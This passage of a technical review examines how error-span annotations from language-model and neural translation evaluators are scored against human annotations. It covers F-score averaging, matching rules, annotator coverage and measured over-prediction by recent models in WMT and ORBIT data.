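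To see how often this matters, they took the human annotations from WMT's 2024 metrics contest and added up to six invented errors to each, one at a time. Each addition moves the annotation further from the original, so the score should fall every time. It did when the original contained errors. When the original was empty, the F-score fell after only 17.3% of more than 800,000 additions, because the first invented error took the score from 1 to 0 and later ones could not lower it further. With six additions per segment, the score would fall after one in six, or 16.7%. The observed figure is slightly higher because some sequences ended early.

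This happens only when researchers compute the F-score segment by segment. If they pool the spans first, each false positive in a clean segment adds to the total marked text and lowers precision.

Lyu and colleagues kept the segment-level score, which they needed for a method of choosing among a model's candidate annotations, and changed the formula instead. Their SoftF1 gives each character a severity value, 1 inside a major error, 0.5 inside a minor one and 0 elsewhere. Let d be the sum of the differences between the two annotations, character by character, and L the length of the translation. Then:

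soft precision = 1 − d / (L + total predicted severity)

soft recall = 1 − d / (L + total gold severity)

SoftF1 is the harmonic mean of soft precision and soft recall. If an evaluator marks a false major error 11 characters long in a clean 45-character translation, SoftF1 is 0.78. A false minor error of the same length gives 0.88. The ordinary F-score is 0 in both cases. In the test that added invented errors, SoftF1 fell after every addition.

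But SoftF1 has its own bias, which favors empty annotations. In the kitchen sentence, if all errors are major, a model that marks "in the kitchen" and "is sleeping" gets 0.70, while a model that marks nothing gets 0.85, although it misses the only error. The ordinary character F-score reverses the ranking, giving the first model 0.44 and the second 0. Errors usually cover a small part of a translation, so an empty annotation agrees with the human one on most characters, and SoftF1 counts that agreement. This makes SoftF1 useful for detecting excess marking, but a high score is weak evidence that a model finds errors.

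### Thirteenth or first

Perrella and colleagues ranked thirteen evaluators on the MQM part of the 2025 contest data, and the order changed drastically depending on the scoring rule. The table shows five of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | Exact match, micro | Partial overlap, micro | MPP, micro | WMT25, micro | MPP, macro | WMT25, macro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoLQA41 (secondary entry) | 13 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
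| Qwen3 235b | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| AIP (secondary entry) | 1 | 7 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| xCOMET-XL | 12 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 13 | 10 |
| GemSpanEval (secondary entry) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

AutoLQA41, a contest entry, ranks last under MPP with micro-averaging but first with macro-averaging. It found very few of the annotators' errors, so its rise shows the same effect as the deletion test, this time in a real system. Qwen3 235b, which marks more errors, ranks lower with macro-averaging than with micro-averaging.

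The matching rule also affects the rankings when the averaging stays the same. AIP drops from first under exact match to twelfth under the WMT25 rule, while xCOMET-XL climbs from twelfth to third. Only GemSpanEval stays near the top throughout. xCOMET's merged spans probably rarely match the gold boundaries exactly, but they cover a lot of gold text.

These reversals make the contest's results harder to interpret. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, conclude that balancing precision and recall remains a challenge. They report both micro- and macro-averaged results. A reader who looked only at the macro-averaged results would think that the evaluators that mark the least achieve the best balance.

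There is a strong case for micro-averaging when studying over-prediction. Macro-averaging can make a model look better for finding fewer errors, and in a clean segment it counts only the first false positive. The choice between partial overlap and MPP is harder.

### The dispute over boundaries

Popov and colleagues acknowledge the objection that partial overlap favours longer spans, but still use partial overlap with τ = 1 as their main rule. They adopted micro-averaging from Perrella and colleagues but rejected MPP as the primary measure because they wanted to know whether an evaluator had identified the annotated error. A model that marks "in the kitchen" has found the mistake, and an editor might well replace all three words with "in the garden". Under MPP, the model loses half of its precision credit because the annotator marked a shorter phrase.

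Human disagreement about boundaries supports their position. Professional annotators have disagreed over whether an error was "sido" or "había sido", and a rule that gives half credit for such a difference partly measures a convention. But partial overlap doesn't reliably show that two evaluators found the same error either. If an annotator marks "kitchen" as a mistranslation and a model marks "in the kitchen" because of the preposition, the spans count as a match.

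Popov and colleagues also scored their evaluators under MPP, so their results show how much the choice of scoring rule matters. Three professional linguists annotated each of the 600 English–Russian translations in their data. They scored the third linguist against each of the other two in the same way as the models.

| | Linguist | Three language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision under partial overlap | 44.3 | 46.2 to 51.2 |
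| Fall in precision under MPP | 5.7 | 14.3 to 19.5 |
| Fall in recall under MPP | 4.9 | 1.6 to 2.2 |

The models lost about three times as much precision as the linguist, but less than half as much recall. Overlong spans would produce this pattern because they cover the gold error completely but also include correct text around it.

The two precision figures also give a rough measure of the excess length. A matched span scores 1 under partial overlap, while under MPP it scores the share of its characters that lie inside the gold span. Dividing MPP precision by partial-overlap precision therefore gives the average share, which is about 87% for the linguist and between 58% and 72% for the models. This assumes that both rules pair up the same spans, which won't always be true, but it separates overlong spans from surplus ones, which neither rule can do alone.

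The choice between the two scoring rules changes who ranks first. Under partial overlap, all three models had higher F-scores than the linguist, who scored 45.5. Under MPP, the linguist's precision and recall give an F-score of about 40, slightly ahead of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 39.6. Perrella and colleagues had warned that partial overlap favours evaluators that mark longer spans. These models mark longer spans than the linguist, which may explain some of their lead under that rule.

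As a third rule, Popov and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 both sets of annotations and told it to match those that described the same error, even if the boundaries differed. The linguist's F-score rose to 53.1, and the models scored between 51.7 and 54.1. A system that merges the output of three models scored 56.4. The linguist's higher score suggests that GPT-5.4 matched some annotations that share no characters, such as when one person marks a name and another marks the abbreviation that doesn't fit it. Popov and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because GPT-5.4 was also one of the evaluators being judged and may share the models' tendencies.

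Matching by meaning is closest to the intended measure, and under it the single models have no clear lead over the linguist. On this evidence, partial overlap is adequate for checking whether a particular model detected a particular error, but it is a poor basis for comparing evaluators whose spans differ in length or for saying that a model has overtaken human annotators.

Lyu and colleagues don't settle how to score the boundaries of error spans. They note that character-overlap scores, including their own, don't measure boundaries separately, and that the right measure may depend on whether the user wants an approximate location, an exact one or a diagnosis.

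Some researchers compromise by requiring a substantial overlap. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a criterion abbreviated as OC. In its example, a human span of 60 characters and a candidate span of 40 count as a match because they share 34 characters. The abbreviation fits the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared characters by the length of the shorter span and gives 0.85 here. A threshold on that coefficient excludes pairs that overlap only slightly, but it doesn't penalise overlong spans. If the human span is "kitchen", the coefficient is 1 for "in the kitchen" and also for a span covering the whole sentence.

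## When a false positive is an error that people missed

Every matching rule counts a predicted span as false if the annotator marked nothing there. This is fair only if annotators mark every error. Suppose a translation says "cat" where it should say "dog" and "kitchen" where it should say "garden", and a hurried annotator marks only "cat". A model that marks both words gets a precision of 1/2, although both are errors.

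The argument that thin human annotation explains much of the apparent over-prediction has three premises:

1. Annotators leave many real errors unmarked.
2. An evaluator that marks one of those errors gets a false positive for it.
3. The measured precision of an evaluator therefore depends on how thoroughly people annotated the test data.

The main objection is that annotators may have read the words in question and seen nothing wrong with them.

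### Careful annotators mark more errors

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) hired 13 professional translators to re-annotate English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 contest. They used 497 source segments, each with one human translation and seven from the top-rated systems. Their protocol, RATE, has about ten error categories and five severity levels. Levels 4 and 5 correspond to major errors, levels 2 and 3 correspond to minor ones, and level 1 is for "negligible or arguable" errors. Annotators also score accuracy and fluency separately.

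A second group annotated the same translations under ESA. They were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but they didn't need a degree or experience in translation. The table compares both groups with WMT's original annotators.

| Annotators | Protocol | Median time per segment | Errors per segment | Major errors per segment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMT's annotators | ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
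| Second group | ESA | 2.46 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Expert linguists | RATE | 6.31 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The experts differed from WMT's annotators in training, time and protocol, so we can't tell from their figure alone which of these mattered. But the second group used ESA, as WMT's annotators did, and still marked five times as many errors. Popov and colleagues had added examples of typical English–Russian errors to the guidelines, which may have helped. They conclude that the choice of annotators may matter more than the protocol.

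The experts covered 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had found, while WMT's annotators covered only 21% of the experts' errors. The second group covered 52% of the experts' errors, and the experts covered 65% of theirs. These percentages are somewhat inflated because a segment with no errors to find counts as 100% covered. This raises the 90% most, since WMT's annotators left many segments unmarked. The 21% may also be too high, because WMT's annotators made 0.65 marks per segment and the experts found 4.66 errors, so coverage could be at most 14% if each mark can match only one error.

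Two other experiments show annotators overlooking errors that they would surely have recognised. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) planted nonsense in some translations to check whether professional translators were paying attention. One sentence read "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never." Translators using ordinary ESA marked the planted text only 56% of the time.

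*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) gave professional annotators their own earlier MQM annotations to revise. They deleted about 10% of their marks and added 30% more in Chinese–English and 41% more in English–German. Since the same people applied the same standards both times, most of the additions are probably errors they had missed.

### How missing marks lower precision

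Suppose an evaluator marks N spans and a share p of them are real errors, so p is its true precision. The gold annotation contains a share c of all real errors, its coverage, and nothing else. If the annotators were as likely to mark the errors that the evaluator found as any others, then N × p × c of the evaluator's spans will match the gold annotation. Dividing by N gives

observed precision = true precision × coverage

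With the 21% coverage of WMT's annotators, an evaluator whose marks were all right would have an observed precision of 0.21, and one whose marks were right four times out of five would have 0.17. An observed precision of 0.10 would mean that almost half of the evaluator's marks were right.

The formula assumes that evaluators and annotators miss errors independently, which is unlikely, since both should notice a glaring mistranslation more easily than a slightly stiff phrase. If they did miss errors independently, an evaluator would also find the same share of the errors in a sparse gold annotation as in a thorough one. In the RATE study, GPT-4o with the GEMBA-MQM prompt found 85% of the errors that WMT's annotators marked but only 44% of those that the experts marked. xCOMET found 81% and 33%. Counting unmarked segments as fully covered explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

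So a sparse gold annotation contains a larger share of the errors that an evaluator finds than its average coverage suggests. Observed precision will be higher than the formula predicts, and dividing it by 0.21 would overstate the evaluator's true precision.

### What human annotators score against each other

Popov and colleagues compared matching rules on 600 English–Russian translations from a larger study, published in October 2026, that introduced a family of evaluators called ORBIT. The study used 300 English segments, averaging 377 characters, from WMT's 2024 and 2025 contests, with two translations of each. The selection favoured difficult segments whose translations differed. The translations came from fourteen sources, including WMT's human references.

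Three linguists annotated each translation independently under RATE, taking a median of 14 minutes per segment. Popov and colleagues scored the third linguist, as well as less qualified annotators, against the other two. "Assessors" were native Russian speakers with advanced English but no formal training in translation. The table uses partial overlap and pools all spans. Severe errors are those that the gold expert rated 4 or 5.

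| Annotators | Precision | Recall | Recall on severe errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third expert | 44.3 | 46.8 | 65.3 |
| Assessors, two translations side by side | 47.1 | 39.3 | 55.7 |
| Assessors, one translation at a time | 46.4 | 31.8 | 49.8 |
| WMT's annotators | 61.9 | 12.3 | 26.6 |

More than half of the spans that a professional translator marks count as false positives against another professional's annotation. An evaluator with 45% precision therefore performs as well as an expert by this measure, and precision near 100% isn't a realistic target.

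WMT's annotators have the highest precision and by far the lowest recall. Dividing recall by precision shows that they marked only about a fifth as many spans as an expert. They seem to have marked mainly the obvious errors, on which others tend to agree. Their high precision is further evidence that misses are not independent. If misses were independent and every mark were a real error, no annotator could have a precision above 44.3%, the share of the third expert's errors that a gold expert also marked.

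The low coverage of WMT's annotations lowers the measured precision of some evaluators more than others. About 21% of the experts' marks were severe errors. Since WMT's annotators found 26.6% of those and 12.3% of all errors, they must have found about 8.5% of the rest. Measured against their annotations, an evaluator that was always right would have a precision of about 27% if it reported only severe errors and about 8.5% if it reported only slight ones.

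### Precision against MQM and ESA

WMT's 2025 contest used both the MQM and ESA protocols, and WMT's ESA annotators usually mark fewer errors than its MQM annotators. Perrella and colleagues rescored the contest's evaluators with partial credit and micro-averaging. Average precision was 21.57% and average recall 16.95% against the MQM annotations, compared with 10.19% and 20.55% against the ESA annotations. The ratio of recall to precision shows that the evaluators marked less than the MQM annotators but about twice as much as the ESA annotators. The MQM and ESA data cover different language pairs, however, so the protocol may not explain the whole difference.

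Popov and colleagues tested their single-call evaluator, ORBIT-SC, on all three kinds of annotation. ORBIT-SC is GPT-5.4 prompted with short instructions and two annotated examples. The "amount marked" column is recall divided by precision, which under partial overlap is the number of spans the evaluator marked per gold span.

| Data | Protocol | ORBIT-SC precision | Amount marked | Precision of another human |
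| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–Russian | RATE | 46.2 | 1.1 | 44.3 |
| English–German | MQM | 37.1 | 1.1 | 40.7 |
| Chinese–English | MQM | 49.5 | 1.0 | 41.5 |
| Czech–German | ESA | 22.1 | 1.8 | 36.0 |
| English–Italian | ESA | 11.6 | 5.2 | 20.3 |
| English–Chinese | ESA | 10.7 | 5.7 | 18.1 |

ORBIT-SC marks about as much as the annotators on the RATE and MQM data, but almost six times as much on the English–Chinese ESA data. The ESA result alone would make it look like a severe over-predictor. The two examples in its prompt come from densely annotated RATE data, which may encourage it to mark more than an ESA annotator would. However, the other prompts that Popov and colleagues tried also had low precision on ESA data, including one adapted from the ESA guidelines, which had 14.6% precision on English–Chinese.

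Human precision also falls on ESA data, to about 20% for English–Italian and English–Chinese, so the gold annotation must explain part of the drop. But ORBIT-SC's precision matches or nearly matches another human's on the RATE and MQM data, and is only about 60% of the human's on ESA. The second ESA annotator also marks few errors, probably the obvious ones, which gives that annotator an advantage over ORBIT-SC when the gold annotation is sparse. Perrella and colleagues point out that WMT's 2025 ESA data doesn't guarantee that repeated annotations of a translation came from different people, so the human figures may also be too high.

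### Missed errors or different opinions

These results show that precision depends on the annotation, but not that the unmatched spans are real errors. Two equally careful annotators can disagree about whether a phrase is wrong. ESA leaves particular room for such disagreement. Kocmi and colleagues, who designed it, note that marking errors without classifying them encourages annotators to follow their individual beliefs.

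*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured how far people agree. It counted any overlap between error spans as a match, and for severity it also required the same label.

| F-score between two human annotations | WMT 2023, MQM | WMT 2025, ESA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.23 |
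| Segments without errors | 0.10 | 0.47 |

On the MQM data, annotators hardly ever agreed that a segment was free of errors. Almaghout and colleagues attribute this to long segments and to disputes over whether a small imperfection is a minor error. But taste can't explain all of the disagreement. When a match also required the same category, agreement was 0.19 for awkward style but only 0.14 for spelling. Few spelling mistakes are a matter of opinion, so annotators must have overlooked many of them or categorized them differently.

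A second round of annotation added many marks but left most of the disagreement between annotators, which suggests that oversight was not the main cause. Riley and colleagues measured the character overlap between annotations from separate groups of people, with half credit for matches of different severity. The F-score was between 0.31 and 0.35 for first annotations, and between 0.36 and 0.39 after both sets of annotations had gone through a second round.

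The ORBIT experts marked about 5.3 errors per segment, and each marked roughly 45% of what a colleague marked. If all their marks were real errors and they differed only because of independent oversights, each segment would contain about twelve errors. The source segments are about 60 words long, so that would be one error for every five source words, in translations that Popov and colleagues call publication-grade. If everyone tends to find the same obvious errors, the true number would be even higher. It seems more likely that the experts often disagreed about what was wrong.

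A thorough gold annotation can also contain trivial complaints. In the ORBIT data, 57% of the experts' marks concern fluency. The RATE guidelines give a debatable example of a mistranslation, a literal Russian translation of "digital rights management", which they count as an error because another term is better known, although the literal one means the same thing. An evaluator's mark on this phrase is a true positive when compared with one expert's annotation and may be a false positive when compared with another's.

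But trivial complaints don't explain why the experts in the first RATE study marked more errors than WMT's annotators. Only 0.33 of the 4.66 errors that the experts marked per segment were negligible or arguable, and the experts marked eight times as many major errors as WMT's annotators. The second group, which used WMT's definition of a major error, marked almost as many major errors as the experts. Stricter grading may explain some of this difference, but not why WMT's annotators left most of these errors unmarked.

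Some surplus marks also seem to have little to do with quality. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) compared xCOMET with the human annotations from WMT's 2025 contest. xCOMET marked 6.77 spans per paragraph where a human annotator marked 0.72, a ratio of 9.4. For translations into Chinese and Japanese, the ratio reached 39–42. The RATE experts marked about seven times as many errors as WMT's annotators, so missed errors might partly explain a ratio of 9.4, but a ratio of 40 almost certainly has some other cause.

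Translations with more real errors should also get lower scores. The number of xCOMET spans had a correlation of −0.14 with the human score, compared with −0.69 for the number of human spans. The comparison favours the human spans, because ESA annotators assign a score just after marking the errors, and errors they missed can't lower it. Still, if most of xCOMET's extra spans were real errors, its correlation would probably be stronger.

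### Asking people to judge the marks

The most direct test is to show people the spans that only a model marked and ask whether they are errors. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* includes a manual comparison of human and model spans, but only as a sanity check. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) judged, one by one, model annotations of errors in texts generated from data, such as weather forecasts, and of propaganda techniques in news articles. They left out translation because they didn't know most of the target languages well enough.

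In a review that hid which model had made each annotation, 49.5% of 216 model annotations were judged correct. The correct ones had a character overlap of only 51% with human annotations, even ignoring the category, so a model's mark can be right where people marked nothing. When the same test was applied to 108 crowdworker annotations of the generated texts, 45% were judged correct and 29% plainly wrong. A gold annotation can therefore contain false errors as well as gaps, which the coverage formula ignores.

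The closest evidence for translation comes from experiments in which annotators start from a model's marks. In one by Zouhar and colleagues, GPT-4 marked errors in English–German translations and professional translators corrected the marks. GPT-4 marked 1.51 errors per segment, translators who started from its marks ended up with 1.63, and translators working alone marked 0.45. Those who started from GPT-4's marks accepted most of them, although those working alone had left most of the same spans unmarked.

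One explanation is that the model found errors that people miss. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever is already on the screen. Zouhar and colleagues consider this bias low, because translators made as many changes at the end of the task as at the beginning. Translators with assistance also noticed 71% of the planted nonsense, which the model's marks deliberately left out, compared with 56% without assistance. But these tests show whether translators still look for errors that the model missed, not whether they reject its false positives.

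A third result suggests that acceptance depended partly on how far translators trusted the model. They accepted 84% of its marks in the document just before one with planted nonsense and 73% in the document just after it, although the marks were presumably no worse in the later documents.

When translators resized a span, they shortened it in 78.5% of cases. Apparently, the model had often found a real problem but marked too much text around it.

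Popov and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 600 further segments and their three-model evaluator, ORBIT-MC. Experts first annotated the segments alone and marked 5.60 spans per segment. After seeing ORBIT-MC's report, which listed 8.09 spans per segment, they increased their count to 7.04. Only 0.11 of the 1.44 added spans per segment were major errors. A different group of experts, who saw the report before they began, marked 6.00 spans per segment.

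The experts' total rose by 26%, but the report may not have been the reason. In the experiment by Riley and colleagues, annotators who revised their own work without help ended up with 19% more marks in one language pair and 31% more in the other. Popov and colleagues had no control group that rechecked their work without the report, and they note that their experiment measures changes in annotation rather than correctness.

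Riley and colleagues tested whether annotators reject false errors. They marked one or two random words as major errors, choosing from words that none of three annotators had marked. In other documents, annotators revised marks by another person or by one of two automatic evaluators, GPT-4 with the GEMBA-MQM prompt and a fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Pro. The researchers didn't tell the annotators where the marks came from.

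| Language pair | Source of the marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese–English | another annotator | 61.9% | 12.8% | 25.3% |
| Chinese–English | automatic evaluator | 48.0% | 23.3% | 28.7% |
| Chinese–English | planted at random | 12.8% | 4.9% | 82.3% |
| English–German | another annotator | 67.3% | 11.7% | 20.9% |
| English–German | automatic evaluator | 47.5% | 27.6% | 24.9% |
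| English–German | planted at random | 24.8% | 4.4% | 70.8% |

Annotators deleted only a slightly larger share of the evaluators' error marks than of another person's. However, these evaluators marked few errors, and people working alone found 2.7 times as many. Annotators would probably delete a larger share of the marks from a model that over-predicts.

The planted errors make it possible to correct for careless acceptance. Let r be the share of the evaluators' marks that are real errors. If annotators never delete a real error, then

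share not deleted = r + (1 − r) × share of false errors not deleted

For English–German, annotators kept 75.1% of the evaluators' marks and 29.2% of the planted marks, which gives r = 0.65. Chinese–English gives the same value. If annotators wrongly delete a tenth of the real errors, as they did with their own marks, r rises to about 0.75.

Both values are well above the usual precision of such evaluators. On data from the same WMT contest, Popov and colleagues used the same prompt with GPT-5.4 and measured a precision of 35.5% for English–German and 44.3% for Chinese–English. If the older evaluators had similar precision, roughly 40% to 60% of their false positives were real errors.

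This estimate is fragile, because annotators can reject a random word marked as a major error more easily than a plausible false error marked by a language model. If annotators accepted half of the plausible false errors, r would fall to 0.50 for English–German and 0.43 for Chinese–English. About a fifth of the English–German false positives and none of the Chinese–English ones would then be real errors.

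Another result from Riley and colleagues makes the lowest values less likely. They compared annotations that started from automatic marks with separate annotations that people made and revised without seeing a model's output. Starting from automatic marks increased agreement with these separate annotations in almost every comparison and never reduced it. If annotators had mostly been accepting false errors, agreement should have fallen.

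## How much models of 2025 and 2026 over-predict

DeepSeek-V3.2 marks more than twice as many errors as a professional linguist does in the same translations. Most other recent models mark about as many as the linguist, or fewer. Whether a model marks too many spans therefore depends on the model, but also on the prompt, which can double its count, and on the gold annotation, since the same count can be about right against one annotation and far too high against another. Marking spans that are too long is a more common fault.

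### Twelve models with the same prompt

For the ORBIT study, Popov and colleagues gave twelve models the same brief instructions and two annotated examples. Each model marked errors in the 600 English–Russian translations that three linguists had annotated. The span counts in the table leave out errors rated as negligible. Precision and recall are percentages, computed under partial overlap with all spans pooled.

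| Evaluator | Spans per segment | Major spans per segment | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.96 | 6.12 | 17.4 | 41.8 |
| Grok-4 | 7.03 | 1.36 | 35.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.67 | 0.93 | 45.6 | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.65 | 1.68 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.57 | 1.55 | 46.2 | 51.5 |
| **Third linguist** | 5.28 | 1.01 | 44.3 | 46.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.09 | 0.77 | 46.9 | 47.8 |
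| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.02 | 1.10 | 45.6 | 45.8 |
| Qwen-235B | 4.94 | 1.66 | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.84 | 1.09 | 42.1 | 40.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.39 | 1.09 | 51.2 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.26 | 0.90 | 49.9 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.96 | 0.66 | 49.1 | 38.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 marks twelve spans per segment, of which about two match a gold error. GPT-5.4 finds more gold errors with fewer than half as many spans. DeepSeek-V3.2 also rates half of its spans as major, compared with a fifth for the linguist, and 15.3% of its major spans match a major gold error, compared with 65.3% of the linguist's.

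Grok-4 over-predicts less severely, marking a third more spans than the linguist. Its recall is slightly lower than GPT-5.4's, even though GPT-5.4 marks 1.5 fewer spans per segment. DeepSeek-R1 has about the same precision as Grok-4 but marks only 7% more spans than the linguist, so its main problem is marking the wrong places.

The linguist's span count is a fairly stable reference point. The two gold annotations contain 5.48 and 5.22 spans per segment, including negligible ones, so these experts mark similar numbers of spans even though they often disagree on where the errors are.

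Newer versions of a model don't consistently mark more or fewer error spans than older ones. GPT-5.2 marked a quarter fewer spans than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 marked nearly as many as GPT-4.1. A developer who switches to a newer version would have to measure the span count again.

### The GEMBA-MQM prompt marks too little

Popov and colleagues also ran four of these models with the older GEMBA-MQM prompt. The table compares that prompt with the ORBIT prompt. "Amount marked" is again recall divided by precision.

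| Model | Amount marked, GEMBA-MQM | Amount marked, ORBIT | Precision, GEMBA-MQM | Precision, ORBIT | Recall on severe errors, GEMBA-MQM | Recall on severe errors, ORBIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 | 1.11 | 43.0 | 46.2 | 45.0 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 42.1 | 49.9 | 39.6 | 64.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 43.8 | 46.9 | 42.6 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.79 | 45.4 | 49.1 | 40.2 | 62.2 |

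With GEMBA-MQM, all four models mark about half as many spans as the experts. Their precision is slightly lower than with the ORBIT prompt, even though an evaluator that marks fewer spans usually gains precision by keeping only the most certain ones. The models also miss more than half of the severe errors, which Popov and colleagues take as a sign that the models overlook real problems and don't merely divide errors up differently.

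The same prompt can appear to over-predict errors when the gold annotations are sparser. With GPT-5.4, GEMBA-MQM marks 0.7 to 0.8 spans per gold span on WMT's MQM data, but on the ESA data it marks 1.7 for English–Italian and 2.6 for English–Chinese.

### The 2025 contest, scored again

Perrella and colleagues used partial credit and micro-averaging to rescore the entries to WMT's 2025 error-span contest. They also added four language models that they prompted themselves. The MQM data covers English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, and the ESA data covers fourteen other language pairs. They ran the four added models only on the MQM data.

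Under partial credit, the amount marked depends on the length of the error spans as well as their number. The ratios are approximate because precision and recall are averaged over language pairs.

| Evaluator | MQM precision | MQM recall | MQM amount marked | ESA precision | ESA recall | ESA amount marked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 235b | 17.4 | 31.5 | 1.8 | – | – | – |
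| GemSpanEval (secondary entry) | 16.3 | 28.6 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 34.0 | 5.7 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 16.4 | 21.4 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 28.5 | 4.2 |
| AutoLQA (primary entry) | 16.0 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 10.6 | 14.6 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.5 | 18.6 | 0.9 | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss 120b | 19.6 | 15.8 | 0.8 | – | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.0 | 14.8 | 0.7 | – | – | – |
| AIP (secondary entry) | 37.3 | 12.0 | 0.3 | 17.0 | 14.8 | 0.9 |
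| AutoLQA41 (secondary entry) | 24.4 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 0.6 |

On the MQM data, AIP's precision is more than twice that of Qwen3 235b, but its recall is well under half of Qwen3's. Qwen3 has the higher F-score, 22.4 against 18.2, and ranks first. Three of the nine evaluators in the table mark more than the annotators do, and six mark less.

The five evaluators with results on both the MQM and the ESA data rank in the same order on each by how much they mark, from GemSpanEval, which marks the most, to AutoLQA41, which marks the least. An evaluator's tendency to mark more or less than others therefore seems to be stable. Whether it marks too much depends on the annotators, and so does its rank by F-score. GemSpanEval's secondary entry has the best F-score of all contest entries on the MQM data but only the sixth best of nine on the ESA data, where AIP comes first.

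xCOMET-XXL shows how far the verdict can swing. It marks about four times as much as the ESA annotators and 1.3 times as much as the MQM annotators. On the ORBIT study's English–Russian data it has a precision of 36.4 and a recall of 18.3, so it marks half as many spans as the linguists. The languages and matching rules differ too, so these ratios aren't strictly comparable, but nobody could say from them that xCOMET simply over-predicts.

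Qwen3's high count may be partly due to how Perrella and colleagues ran it. They switched off its reasoning mode, while the other three models reasoned before answering. Their prompt asked every model to check each error before reporting it, and Qwen3 had to write those checks into its answer. In the ORBIT study, a Qwen model of the same size marked slightly fewer spans than the linguist.

### Models beside a second annotator

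Human annotators also fall far below 100% precision, so 17% or 21% is less poor than it sounds. Perrella and colleagues used four older MQM test sets in which each translation had three annotations by different people. They treated one annotation as gold and scored the other two against it, as they would an evaluator's output. Each cell in the table gives precision and then recall, again with partial credit.

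| | English–German, 2022 | English–Chinese, 2022 | English–German, 2023 | Chinese–English, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotation 1 | 42.7 / 44.6 | 29.9 / 25.5 | 38.0 / 35.5 | 40.2 / 39.5 |
| Human annotation 2 | 39.2 / 43.6 | 36.0 / 25.7 | 39.0 / 37.5 | 44.6 / 39.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.6 / 29.8 | 34.3 / 21.6 | 38.9 / 27.8 | 48.8 / 33.9 |
| Qwen3 235b | 23.6 / 38.9 | 28.9 / 30.9 | 31.2 / 30.4 | 40.1 / 39.5 |
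| gpt-oss 120b | 24.1 / 31.0 | 28.9 / 21.4 | 32.3 / 24.6 | 44.6 / 29.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.1 / 19.9 | 29.9 / 15.2 | 37.8 / 18.5 | 50.3 / 25.7 |

The human annotations have higher F-scores than the models, except that Qwen3 beats one of them in English–Chinese and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats one in Chinese–English. On these test sets, the two Claude models fall short mainly because they miss errors. Sonnet's precision is higher than that of at least one of the two human annotations in three of the four sets, but its recall is lower than theirs in all four. In Chinese–English, Haiku has the highest precision of all and the lowest recall.

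On English–German from 2022, however, all four models are clearly less precise than either human annotation. Qwen3 marked about 1.6 times as much as the gold annotation there, and gpt-oss 1.3 times as much. On the other three sets, Qwen3 marked about as much as the gold annotation and gpt-oss marked less.

Each human row combines the work of a pool of annotators, so it represents typical agreement and not one person's skill.

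### How long the spans are

In the ORBIT study, GPT-5.4 marked about as many errors as the linguist but considerably more text around them. Under partial credit, its ratio of recall to precision rises from 1.1 to 1.9, compared with 1.1 for the linguist, 1.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Few studies report span lengths directly. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* reports them for test questions that DeepL translated from English into nine European languages, including Danish, Hungarian and Lithuanian. One professional per language annotated 25 items. The F-score in the table is calculated over characters and does not take severity into account.

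| Annotator | Spans per item | Median span length, characters | Share of text marked | Character F-score | Estimated character precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xCOMET-XXL | 6.95 | 7.6 | 16% | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Human | 6.05 | 9.9 | 11% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.21 | 19.2 | 10% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-Large | 2.74 | 21.2 | 11% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.40 | 20.3 | 4% | 0.21 | 0.39 |
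| LLaMA-4 | 1.29 | 23.2 | 4% | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The last column is a rough estimate from the two columns before it. Solving the character F-score formula for the shared text gives

shared text = F × (share marked by evaluator + share marked by human) / 2

and dividing the shared text by the evaluator's share gives its precision. A model that marked text at random would have a precision of about 0.11, the share of the text that the humans marked.

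GPT-5.2 marks about half as many spans as the professionals, but each is about twice as long, so it marks almost the same amount of text. This may be because GPT-5.2 marks a phrase with two errors in it as a single span, while a translator marks each word separately.

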